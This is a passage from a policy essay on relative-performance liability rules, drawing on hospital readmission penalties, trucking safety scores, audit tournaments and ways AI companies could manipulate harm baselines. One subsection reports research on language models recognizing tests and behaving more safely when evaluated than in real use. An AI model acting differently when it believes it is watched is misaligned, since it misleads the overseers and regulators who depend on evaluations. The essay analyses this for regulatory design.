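Suppose many hospitals each treat 200 heart failure patients a year, and all have the same true readmission rate of 20%. In any one year, chance alone will put about half of them above 20%, and that half will average about 22.3%. The next year, the same hospitals will average about 20%. If a regulator had penalized them in between, it would see an improvement of 2.3 percentage points and might well credit the penalty. The other half would get worse by the same amount, but nobody would have been tracking them.

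Joshi and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that regression to the mean explained a large part of the improvement at hospitals that had started with poor results. If so, the improvement at penalized hospitals is a poor measure of the program's effect. But regression to the mean doesn't explain the national decline in readmissions, because hospitals that improve after bad luck are offset in the average by hospitals that get worse after good luck.

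The blending in CMS's formula deals with the same problem before the penalty instead of after it. A court could do the same for AI systems. In the earlier example, a new robotaxi fleet had 10 crashes in 2 million miles, where human drivers would have had 8. The court could give the fleet's own record a weight of 20% and the human figure 80%, and treat the fleet as having had 8.4 crashes. The drawback is that blending also makes a dangerous small fleet look safer. One with 16 crashes over the same distance would count as having had 9.6.

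### Patients who came back without being readmitted

A hospital can treat a returning patient without readmitting her. The emergency department can treat her and send her home, or the hospital can keep her "under observation", sometimes overnight and in an ordinary bed. Medicare classifies observation as outpatient care, so it doesn't count as a readmission.

Zuckerman and colleagues found that the share of patients with the targeted conditions who had an observation stay within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. They nevertheless concluded that hospitals hadn't simply relabeled readmissions as observation stays. Observation stays were rising at nearly the same pace before the law, and they rose for other conditions too. Hospitals with larger increases in observation stays also didn't tend to have larger reductions in readmissions (the correlation was −0.03).

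Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) objected in a reply, *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 percentage points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. If no patient had both, the share who returned for either kind of stay fell by only 1.6 points.

The auditors explain most of the growth in observation stays better than the penalties do. Between 2010 and 2012 the payments they denied rose from $60 million to $2.1 billion, according to MedPAC, and observation grew just as much among people who hadn't recently been in the hospital. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission* (2018) tested whether hospitals were relabeling readmissions of heart failure patients as observation stays. A hospital trying to avoid a penalty would have a reason to do this on day 29 after discharge but not on day 31. The study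 compared patients on either side of the 30-day cutoff and found no overall evidence of a shift to observation.

But whatever the hospitals' motives, the readmission rate exaggerated the improvement in how many patients stayed well enough to remain at home. Even Zuckerman and colleagues' combined measure of returns for readmission or observation rose slightly after penalties began. *Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge for Medical Conditions*, a 2019 *BMJ* study, also counted emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. It found that total returns increased between 2012 and 2015 because emergency visits and observation stays rose by more than readmissions fell. MedPAC examined 2010 to 2016 and concluded that the program had not increased emergency visits or observation stays, according to ACDIS's *MedPAC analyzes readmissions reduction program, recommends increased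 E/M rates*. The *BMJ* study begins after most of the decline in readmissions had happened, which probably partly explains its less favorable result.

The measure also excludes patients whose first stay is for observation, so their returns to the hospital don't count. Healthcare Dive reported on an analysis of eight years of insurance claims in which returns after a full admission fell from 17.8% to 15.5%, while returns after an observation stay rose from 10.9% to 14.8%. By 2015, observation made up 43% of the hospital stays that began in an emergency department.

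### Did more patients die?

The most troubling possibility was that hospitals turned away patients who needed to be admitted. The readmission measure would not detect this, because a patient who dies at home ten days after discharge without being readmitted counts the same as one who recovers.

In 2018 Wadhera and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that deaths within 30 days of discharge had risen relative to the earlier trend after the program was announced among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among heart attack patients. The increase was mainly among patients who had not returned to the hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing readmissions.

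MedPAC found no harm, partly because it counted deaths from admission until 30 days after discharge, so a death in the hospital counted the same as one at home. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 50 die in the hospital and 90 die within a month of leaving. A few years later, among another 1,000 patients, hospice care lets 20 go home who would have died in the hospital, so 30 die there and 110 die within a month of leaving. The total is still 140, but the death rate after discharge has risen from 9.5% to 11.3%. Wadhera and colleagues also found no significant increase when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission.

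The patients had also changed. Auditors discouraged short stays for milder cases, so the heart failure patients who were still admitted were probably sicker in ways that the risk adjustment missed. More of them would have died even if their care had stayed the same.

Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) found that the hospitals that reduced readmissions most did not have more deaths, even though the study counted only deaths after discharge. MedPAC's hospital-level results agreed. Gupta found that the penalties led to fewer deaths from heart attacks. The earlier version of Gupta's paper associates the program with a 3% fall in deaths within 30 days and a 5% fall in readmissions.

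The evidence therefore mostly contradicts the claim that the penalties killed people. It is strongest for heart attacks, where the original study found no increase in deaths, and weaker for heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital-level comparison could also miss harm to a small group of patients whom hospitals turned away, if better discharge planning saved others at the same time.

### Hospitals with poor patients

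For its first six years the program compared every hospital with the national average, a ratio of 1.0. The risk adjustment covered age and illness but not poverty. A patient who can't afford her medicine or has nobody at home to help is more likely to be readmitted, however good the hospital was.

*Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions without Hurting Patient Outcomes* (Yang, Huckfeldt and colleagues, 2022) notes that hospitals that treat many poor patients paid a disproportionate share of the penalties. According to MedPAC, 89% of hospitals with high shares of poor patients and 92% of major teaching hospitals faced a penalty in 2017. Penalties that year totaled about $526 million.

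Congress ordered a change in December 2016. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has sorted hospitals into five groups of similar size by the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for full Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes (CMS, *New Stratified Methodology Hospital-Level Impact File User Guide*, 2017). For each condition, the median of a hospital's group replaces the old threshold of 1.0.

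Suppose the median ratio for heart failure is 0.98 among hospitals with the fewest poor patients and 1.03 among those with the most. Under the old rule, a hospital with a ratio of 1.01 would have paid a penalty in either group. Under the new rule, it pays only if it is in the first group. Because the law required Medicare's total savings to stay the same, lower penalties for hospitals with many poor patients meant higher penalties for others.

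Peer grouping makes it unnecessary to decide how much of a hospital's high ratio comes from poverty and how much from poor care. Hospitals escape penalties for whatever is typical of their group, even if that includes discharging patients too hastily. Including poverty in the risk adjustment instead has the same weakness. A legislature that grouped clinics by income before comparing their diagnostic AI would face this problem too. Grouping would be fairer to a developer whose software runs on old scanners, but it could set a lower standard of safety for those clinics' patients.

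### The current rules

CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the program's conditions. Sepsis will affect payment from fiscal year 2030, after hospitals have received two years of confidential trial results. Some objected that sepsis patients vary too much for a uniform definition, but CMS considered its measure well enough tested. HFMA reports an expected cost of about $63,500 more per penalized hospital, and about $170 million in total.

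CMS has also shortened the data collection period from three years to two, so that results are more recent. Even so, a sepsis patient who left the hospital in July 2026 will first affect payments in October 2029, more than three years later. A robotaxi company would have replaced its software many times by then. A shorter period would fix this, but it would include fewer cases, so chance would affect the results more.

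The pandemic showed that comparing hospitals with one another protects them from events nobody controls only if those events affect them all alike. Covid did not hit every hospital equally or at the same time. CMS dropped pneumonia from the penalties for fiscal year 2023, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) Archives*, and excluded data from December 2019 to June 2020. The calculation for fiscal year 2024 therefore used 29 months of data instead of 36, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023).

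The regulation, eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, bars hospitals from challenging the method, the choice of conditions or the period of data in court. A hospital has 30 days to point out errors in the calculation, but it can't correct the underlying claims. A country could hardly impose liability on AI companies without letting them go to court, so they would be as free to dispute the figures as the British water companies are.

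### From payment cuts to damages

The readmission penalty is structured as a kind of excess-harm rule, so a hospital just above the median pays very little. Hospitals still have an incentive to manipulate their figures, even though they lose only about half a percent of their Medicare payments on average and a cap limits the loss. An AI company facing damages for every injury would have much more to gain from changing how it classifies injuries.

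The hospital evidence also supports counting harm broadly. Readmissions, observation stays and emergency visits can replace one another, so a rule that counts only readmissions rewards hospitals for replacing them with the other two. A liability rule for medical AI that counted only hospital admissions after bad advice would have the same flaw. Car injury rates are less vulnerable to this problem because a broken leg is harm wherever doctors treat it, whereas a readmission may be what a patient needs.

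The biggest difference from liability is that Medicare keeps the penalty and the readmitted patient receives nothing. CMS can therefore make rough adjustments without taking compensation away from anyone. It can ignore a condition for which a hospital had only 20 cases, count 120 readmissions as 110 because some were probably bad luck, and cap the penalty at 3%. If a court treated injuries the same way, 20 people hurt by a small company's robotaxis might have no claim, and 120 people hurt by a larger company's robotaxis would have to share damages for 110 injuries.

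## What happens when regulators punish the lowest-ranked?

The law that created the readmission penalty also created a Medicare penalty for infections and injuries that patients suffer in the hospital, and this one depends on rank. The worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1% of their Medicare payments, and the rest lose nothing.

Suppose five hospitals have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 infections per 1,000 patients, an average of 5. A rule that charged for harm above the average would charge the last hospital for 6 infections per 1,000 patients. A rank rule would charge it a fixed sum for ranking last. If all five then improve, four to a rate of 1.0 and the last to 1.1, the average becomes 1.02 and the charge under the average rule falls by about 99%. The charge under the rank rule stays the same, although the last hospital now has only one more infection per 10,000 patients than the others.

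Under a rank rule, a hospital can escape the penalty only if another takes its place. If the worst hospital closes, the next one above the cutoff is penalized even though its own performance hasn't changed. The incentive to improve is also uneven. A hospital near the cutoff has a lot to gain from preventing a few infections, but one far below it could halve its infections and still pay the full penalty.

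### Medicare's penalty for the worst quarter

The penalty began in October 2014. CMS scores hospitals on six measures. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* lists them as a composite of patient safety events, taken from billing claims, and five kinds of infection, including those from surgery, catheters and the bacterium *C. difficile*. CMS converts each result x to a standard score,

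z = (x − national mean) / standard deviation

after pulling in extreme values. According to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, a hospital's total is the equally weighted average of its scores, and it loses 1% if the total is above the 75th percentile. If every hospital halved its infections, the mean and the standard deviation would halve too, and no hospital's score would change.

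Unlike the readmission penalty, this one lets good results offset bad ones. In an example CMS published, a hospital is nearly two standard deviations worse than average on one measure and almost as much better on another. Its six scores average −0.08, so it avoids the penalty.

The 1% penalty applies to more money than the readmission penalty does. According to the California Hospital Association, it covers payments such as the extra money Medicare provides for training doctors and treating poor patients. A hospital with $50 million in base payments and $20 million in these extra payments would lose $700,000. A hospital that scored slightly better, perhaps because it had one fewer infection, would lose nothing.

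Luck can easily account for a difference that small. If all hospitals were equally safe and their scores differed only by chance, a quarter of them would still lose money each year. Over four years, 68% would lose money at least once.

*Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* notes that hospitals serving many poor patients tend to perform worse, which makes them more likely to lose money. The readmission program now compares such hospitals with one another, but this program uses one national cutoff. A hospital that tests patients more thoroughly may also find more infections and rank lower for it.

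There is little sign that the penalty has made patients safer. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, which the program targets, with infections after operations it doesn't target. The difference between the changes in the two groups was not statistically significant. But the data end in September 2015, only a year after the penalties began, so the study could have missed a slower improvement.

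Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, call the wider evidence mixed. Early evaluations reported a fall in hospital-acquired conditions, but later studies found no clear link between being penalized and providing worse care. They suspect that CMS's frequent scoring changes are partly responsible. The early reductions are also weak evidence for the penalty, because a second Medicare program began rewarding and penalizing hospitals for infections around the same time. The penalty nevertheless continues under the rules for fiscal year 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026).

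### Ranking trucking companies

Even a small hospital treats hundreds of patients a year, but many American trucking companies own only a few trucks, and inspectors seldom stop them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) ranks them anyway because it needs a way to choose which companies to investigate. Large trucks and buses had about 125,000 crashes a year from 2009 to 2012, with more than 4,100 deaths, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014).

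The scores come mainly from roadside inspections, which cover about 900 kinds of violation, according to *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*, a National Academies review ordered by Congress. FMCSA sorts the violations into categories such as unsafe driving, gives more weight to serious and recent ones, and adjusts for the company's size or number of inspections. It then ranks the company against others with a similar amount of data, from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst. A company above a set percentile may get a warning letter or be investigated, whereas a badly ranked hospital automatically loses money.

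Small samples are more likely to produce extreme results. Suppose inspectors would find a violation in 10% of inspections at every company. A company with 100 inspections has only a 0.2% chance of a measured violation rate of 20% or more. A company with 10 inspections has a 26% chance of a rate that high, and a 35% chance of no violations at all. A ranking by rate would therefore tend to put companies with few inspections at both ends, even if every company were equally careful.

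GAO found that FMCSA had too little data to compare companies reliably or to link their scores to their risk of crashing, as FleetOwner's *Lack of data undermines CSA program, GAO says* (2014) reported. Among companies with a score for unsafe driving, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely to exceed the threshold as larger ones, according to CCJ's *GAO report criticizes CSA scoring, calls for changes*. Chance alone could produce a gap like this, though small companies may really be more dangerous.

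An obvious remedy is to rank only companies with at least 20 inspections, but this would discard strong evidence from companies with fewer. FMCSA objected that a company whose drivers were texting in 8 of its 10 inspections would escape attention, while one with a few speeding violations in 20 inspections would not. The objection is a good one, because ten inspections can be enough when the result is that extreme. Even if the company's drivers were usually texting in 30% of inspections, which would already be terrible, the chance of finding 8 or more cases in 10 would be only about one in 600.

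FMCSA also pointed out that the companies it identified as high-risk crashed at twice the national average rate. This shows that the scores contain some information, but the figure is an average for the group. It would be the same if half of those companies crashed at three times the national rate and the other half crashed at the national rate. That success rate would be respectable for choosing whom to visit but far too low for deciding whom to punish.

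The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the system was conceptually sound, but recommended that FMCSA spend the next two years developing an item response theory model and replace the existing scoring with it only if it worked well. Such models are best known from educational testing, where they estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. FMCSA's model would estimate a company's underlying safety from its pattern of violations, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

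The uncertainty in a company's score can matter more than its rank. In an example from the National Academies, a regulator wants to find the two worst of five companies. Company 2 has the second-worst estimated score, but the estimate is so uncertain that the company has only a 60% chance of being in the bottom two. Company 3 has a slightly better score but a 96% chance. A regulator who went by the scores alone would pick Company 2, even though Company 3 is more likely to be among the two worst.

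The Department of Transportation planned a standing committee to help FMCSA build and test the model, according to its *item response theory* page. But in 2023 FMCSA announced that it would not adopt the model. It kept the percentiles and chose simpler changes, such as grouping similar violations and using fewer severity weights. It confirmed these changes in November 2024.

The 2017 review made no recommendation on whether the public should see the percentiles, because the committee couldn't make one without a formal study of the consequences, according to Medical Xpress' *New report* (2017). If the percentiles are public, insurers and customers may avoid a company with a bad one, even if FMCSA meant only to investigate it.

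### Competing to avoid an inspection

Economists have studied a deliberate version of this idea, the audit tournament, in which the regulator chooses which firms to inspect by comparing their results. An inspected firm pays only if the inspector finds that it broke the rules.

Punishing the lowest-ranked is appealing because inspections are scarce. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) uses the example of Ontario, whose environment ministry could inspect about 5,000 of 125,000 facilities a year. If it chooses them at random, each facility has a 4% chance of being inspected. If reporting its pollution honestly would cost a firm $10,000 in lost business and the fine for hiding it is $100,000, the expected fine is $4,000, so the firm hides it.

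*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) presents and tests two ways of making firms compete to avoid inspection. In Oestreich's account, the regulator estimates each firm's emissions and concentrates inspections on the firms whose reports fall furthest short of the estimate. The theory predicts high compliance even in some cases where random inspections would produce none, and the laboratory results broadly agreed. Gilpatric and colleagues suggest that such competition may explain why most firms comply most of the time even though inspections are rare and penalties are low.

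The reason is easiest to see with some algebra. Suppose a firm hides u units of pollution. Reporting one more unit would cost it t, P is its chance of inspection, and F(u) is the fine if an inspector comes. With random inspections, the firm hides pollution up to the point where the expected fine for one more hidden unit equals the cost of reporting it:

P × F′(u) = t

In a tournament, hiding one more unit also makes an inspection more likely, so the condition becomes

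P × F′(u) + P′(u) × F(u) = t

The extra term makes hiding more expensive, although the regulator does no more inspections and charges no higher fines.

Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan tested this in the laboratory in *Regulatory performance of audit tournaments and compliance observability* (2016). The 2014 working version describes 120 students playing firms in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, a student chose an output from 0 to 40, which earned the student money but cost the whole group, and then chose how much of it to report, paying 70 cents in experimental money for each unit reported. In half the groups, the computer inspected two of the five students at random. In the others, it estimated each student's output, with a random error of up to 17 units either way, and inspected the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

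The predictions correspond to a fine of F(u) = 0.7u + 0.025u² dollars for hiding u units. With random inspections, a student who is caught hiding 21 units would pay $1.75 more for hiding another. The chance of inspection is 40%, so the expected cost of hiding that unit is 70 cents, the same as the cost of reporting it. In the tournament, hiding it would also raise the chance of inspection by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points. The fine for 21 units is $25.73, so this adds about 76 cents to the expected cost. Hiding 21 units no longer pays, and the predicted number of hidden units falls to 8.9.

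| | Random inspections | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted amount hidden | 21 | 8.9 |
| Amount hidden by inspected students | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Amount hidden by other students | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Group benefit, as a share of the maximum | 61% | 77% |

The students in the tournament hid less than a third as much as the others, and about half as much as the theory predicted. The computer also picked out those who were hiding more. But in both versions, roughly 70% to 90% of students still hid something in a typical round, and the tournament mainly reduced how much they hid. Showing the students one another's photographs and the inspected members' true output made no significant difference.

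Each group could have done better by tacitly agreeing to hide a lot, since two of its members would be inspected whatever the group did. Groups stayed together for 25 rounds and members saw one another's reports, yet hiding remained fairly stable in the tournament, while it grew under random inspections. This is mildly reassuring about collusion, but the students couldn't talk to each other as company executives can, so they are a poor guide to how companies would behave.

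Punishing the lowest-ranked firms may lead them to cause less harm, or only to report it more honestly. *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) tested this with 131 participants in groups of three, with one member of each group facing inspection each round. When participants couldn't see each other's activity, those competing to avoid inspection reported 68 units on average, compared with 25 under random inspections, but their actual activity was about the same, at 88 and 90. When they could see it, activity fell from 90 to 84, a modest step toward the social optimum of 75. In theory, this happens because rivals who see a firm polluting more expect it to report more, so they raise their own reports to avoid inspection, which makes the polluter more likely to be inspected.

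### When the honest firm looks suspicious

An audit tournament works best when the regulator has its own estimate of the truth. Without one, it can only compare the reports and inspect whoever reports the least. This is a serious problem because the lowest report may come from either the biggest liar or the cleanest firm.

Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2025), in *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, ran a tax experiment with 200 participants in the Czech city of Brno. Each received a random income between 0 and 200 crowns and decided how much to declare. In one version, a person's chance of an audit was

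40% − 0.4 percentage points × (own declaration − average declaration of the other four)

Suppose the others declare 70 on average. Someone who earns 20 and declares all of it has a 60% chance of an audit, while someone who earns 180 and declares only 120 has a 20% chance.

Declarations still rose, from an average of 53 under random audits to 63. But poorer participants faced more audits than richer ones, and total revenue, including fines, was not significantly higher. When audits instead depended on how much income people were hiding, as they might if the authority had a rough independent estimate, declarations averaged 71 and revenue increased.

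For AI, the equivalent of a low income is a low rate of harm. A regulator that inspected the developers reporting the fewest injuries would often inspect the safest ones. It would do better to estimate each developer's injuries independently, from insurance claims or hospital records, and look for developers that reported far fewer than the estimate.

The effect also depends on how strongly a firm's rank affects its chance of inspection. Oestreich compares two firms with the same true emissions, one reporting 3 million liters of a toxic substance and the other 9 million. If the regulator inspects each firm in proportion to its rival's report, their chances of inspection are 6% and 2%. If it sends every inspection to the firm with the lower report, they are 8% and 0%. In Oestreich's model, the proportional rule reduces emissions, but the all-or-nothing rule raises them above the level under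 random inspections, because a firm that reports more than its rival is never inspected, however much it hides.

### Five AI developers

Suppose five companies each offer a medical chatbot to the same number of patients. Four of them each injure an average of 20 patients a year, and the fifth, E, injures an average of 30 because it tests its updates carelessly. The actual numbers vary by chance, and the table shows them for one year. The average loss is $100,000 per injury, and the excess-harm rule uses a leave-one-out baseline.

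| Developer | Usual injuries | Injuries this year | Worst-ranked pays for all its harm | Excess-harm rule | Two worst-ranked face inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| B | 20 | 19 | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| C | 20 | 21 | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| D | 20 | 27 | $2.7 million | $625,000 | Yes |
| E | 30 | 26 | Nothing | $500,000 | Yes |

If regulators punish only the lowest-ranked company, D pays $2.7 million for an unlucky year and E, the careless company, pays nothing. If injuries occur independently, E comes last about 79% of the time, so in roughly one year in five regulators punish a company that did nothing wrong. Under the excess-harm rule, D still pays for bad luck, but much less, and E pays too.

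If the regulator inspected the two worst-ranked companies, it would catch E in the inspection about 93% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked two at random. D would have to undergo an inspection, but it would owe nothing if its testing was sound. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, study a version in which firms that do badly become targets for future audits. That approach would work well for E's case, because one year's figures can barely distinguish E from D, but several years' figures could.

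An inspection can also find a fault that all the chatbots share, which a ranking would miss. If all five gave the same dangerous advice about a common drug, each would injure more patients, but their ranks would stay the same. An inspector who found the fault at D could ask the other four about it.

However, the case for an audit tournament is weaker with five developers than with 125,000 factories. A regulator could inspect all five every year, and each company would know to expect it. Ranks would then be more useful for deciding where to send the best specialists and for how long.

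Inspectors also need a standard for judging what they find. Ranking fourth or fifth isn't an offense, so the regulator would have to decide how much testing an update needs, or a court would have to decide whether E's testing was reasonable. A relative performance standard is supposed to make such decisions unnecessary, but here the ranking doesn't. Still, the inspection would produce evidence about E's testing that an injured patient could seldom obtain alone. If the law let patients use that evidence, they could sue E for negligence even in a year when D ranked last.

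## How could AI companies manipulate the baseline?

An AI company supplies many of the figures behind its own rate of harm, r = H / E, so it can meet a relative performance standard without making its system safer. It might report fewer harms, add easy tasks to its exposure, pick a weak comparator, or get its failures counted as someone else's. AI companies facing damages would have more to gain from manipulation than hospitals, which could lower their penalties by recording more diagnoses, or utilities, which could gain revenue by padding their costs.

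The documented examples from AI mostly involve cars and chatbot leaderboards, where companies were competing for good publicity or dealing with a regulator. Few of them prove that a company intended to deceive, but a misleading figure would lead to the wrong verdict even if the company chose it in good faith.

### Harms that never reach the count

In October 2023, after another vehicle had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi struck her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left key details out of its report to NHTSA. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record. The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Leaving out details can matter as much as leaving out the crash if H counts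 only serious injuries and nobody outside the company knows how bad the injury was.

Late reports can have the same effect as missing ones. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to explain more than 120 crash reports, some of which had arrived several months or more after the crash, though the deadline is one or five days after the company learns of it. Tesla blamed the late reports on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA also had allegations that Tesla had never reported some crashes its customers had told it about. If a court calculated r each January from the previous year's reports, a crash in October that the company reported in March would not count.

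A company can also define harm more narrowly for its own system than for people. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, criticizes Tesla for this in its figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human watches. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or similar device goes off, but its human baseline also includes crashes in which a vehicle needed towing and no airbag went off. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes that end with a tow truck, and airbags go off in 60 of them. A system exactly as safe would appear 40% safer. Tesla acknowledges differences in reporting criteria but points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which makes the human rate look too low. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures make it hard to tell which is larger.

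The usual remedy is a common definition of an incident and a second source of data, such as insurance claims or hospital records. The second source matters most for the worst crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the car was so badly damaged.

### Systems that recognize a test

The measured rate of harm, H, can also be too low because a system behaves better during a test than in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of real conversations but in only 0.4% of test conversations that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests and treats the rest as real conversations, its measured rate is 0.7%, and it passes against a baseline of 0.8%.

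Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models classified transcripts as one or the other better than chance, though not as well as people did.

*Xeno-Interpretability* adds that a model can therefore look safer partly because it recognizes the test. Recognizing the test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions there have no consequences.

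It is less clear how much this changes behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites a finding that models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were talking to real users still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested, so they often suspect a test when there isn't one.

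One check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this and found similar levels in both, except in a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the models' internal activity distinguished tests from real use, even though more than 93.9% of samples scored zero for mentioning a test.

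A standard based on injuries in real use largely avoids this problem. The problem would be serious if a legislature applied a rule like Geistfeld's, which relies on tests before release, to chatbots.

### Easy tasks that dilute the hard ones

Suppose a system causes 10 harms per million hard tasks and 1 per million easy ones. It starts with equal numbers of each, and then its developer takes on eight million more easy tasks.

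| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Harms | Harms per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 1 million | 11 | 5.5 |
| After | 1 million | 9 million | 19 | 1.9 |

The overall rate falls by almost two-thirds, although the system is no safer at either kind of task. Fixed task weights correct this. If wₖ is the weight that the rule gives to task k, and rₖ is the system's rate of harm on that task, the adjusted rate is

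r(adjusted) = Σ (wₖ × rₖ)

With weights of one half each, the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, both before and after.

Waymo's method of weighting the human baseline by the fleet's own miles doesn't fully replace fixed weights. Suppose people cause 8 harms per million hard tasks and 2 per million easy ones, while an AI system causes 10 and 1. With an even mix of tasks, the system fails because its rate is 5.5 and the human baseline is 5. If the mix shifts to 90% easy tasks, Waymo's method lowers the baseline to 2.6, but the system's rate drops to 1.9. It passes because its good record on easy tasks outweighs its bad record on hard ones. With weights fixed at the even mix, it would still fail.

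With fixed weights, however, the developer would have received no credit for preventing harm by leaving the hard tasks to people, who do them more safely. The adjusted rate is also unreliable when a company does few hard tasks. A single accident in 10,000 hard tasks gives a measured rate of 100 per million on those tasks, which adds 50 per million to the adjusted rate. Someone must also decide which tasks are hard. If the developer in the table relabeled a million easy tasks as hard, its measured rate on "hard" tasks would fall to 5.5 per million and its adjusted rate to 3.25.

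Tesla's early safety reports show how much a crash-rate comparison can depend on where the cars are driven. They gave crash rates for Teslas using Autopilot (the company's older driver-assistance system) and for Teslas that people drove themselves with only safety features such as automatic braking switched on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) found that Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower, but only 10% lower after adjusting for freeway driving. About 93% of Autopilot's miles were on freeways, compared with 30% for the other cars, and crashes were about twice as common per mile on other roads. With those figures, a system as safe as a human driver on each kind of road would have appeared about 37% safer.

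Tesla now separates highways from other roads, which is an improvement. But Koopman objects that its definition of a highway is unclear and that drivers probably use FSD on easier stretches. For example, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving more dangerous for humans.

### A comparator that is easy to beat

A company can make its system look much safer by choosing a weak human baseline. By Tesla's figures, FSD goes about 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, compared with 1.5 million for the average American car, which makes FSD look 5.9 times as safe. But the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Koopman would instead compare FSD with people driving Teslas with those features on, who go 5 million miles between major collisions by Tesla's own figures. FSD then looks 1.8 times as safe.

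Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 collection of safety evidence, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. Tesla itself calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one. FSD keeps an advantage even against this stricter baseline, with EVWire reporting reductions in major collisions ranging from 40.3% on local streets to 68.8% on larger through roads. These figures describe FSD with a human supervisor, so they don't measure how safe the system would be alone.

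Tesla also helped to construct the national baseline. The government data didn't divide crashes between highways and other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla divided them using the proportions from its own manually driven fleet. A court shouldn't let a defendant supply part of the standard used to decide its liability, even if the estimate is reasonable. A public body could publish the baseline instead, but it would have to collect the data and defend its choices against every company that loses a case under that baseline.

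Companies could manipulate a peer baseline through selective testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

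To measure the advantage of repeated attempts, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, and repeated attempts help because they give a company more chances at a lucky score. Suppose a system's true rate is 5.5 harms per thousand test tasks, and measurements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. A company that tests ten identical copies and publishes the best result will report about 4.7 on average. If that figure became the baseline, a rival that tested an equally safe system once would usually fail to meet it.

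Companies can also train their models for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that had complained about its own treatment on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is still persuasive.

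"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. A leaderboard could adopt both rules without legislation. But companies might test unfinished models less often if every bad result became public.

### Failures that count as someone else's

A system that gives up control just before a crash can leave the human with the blame. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of designing Autopilot this way to avoid blame, and giving up control may be reasonable when a system can't handle a situation. But if H included only crashes in which the software was driving at the moment of impact, many of these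 crashes would count as human failures.

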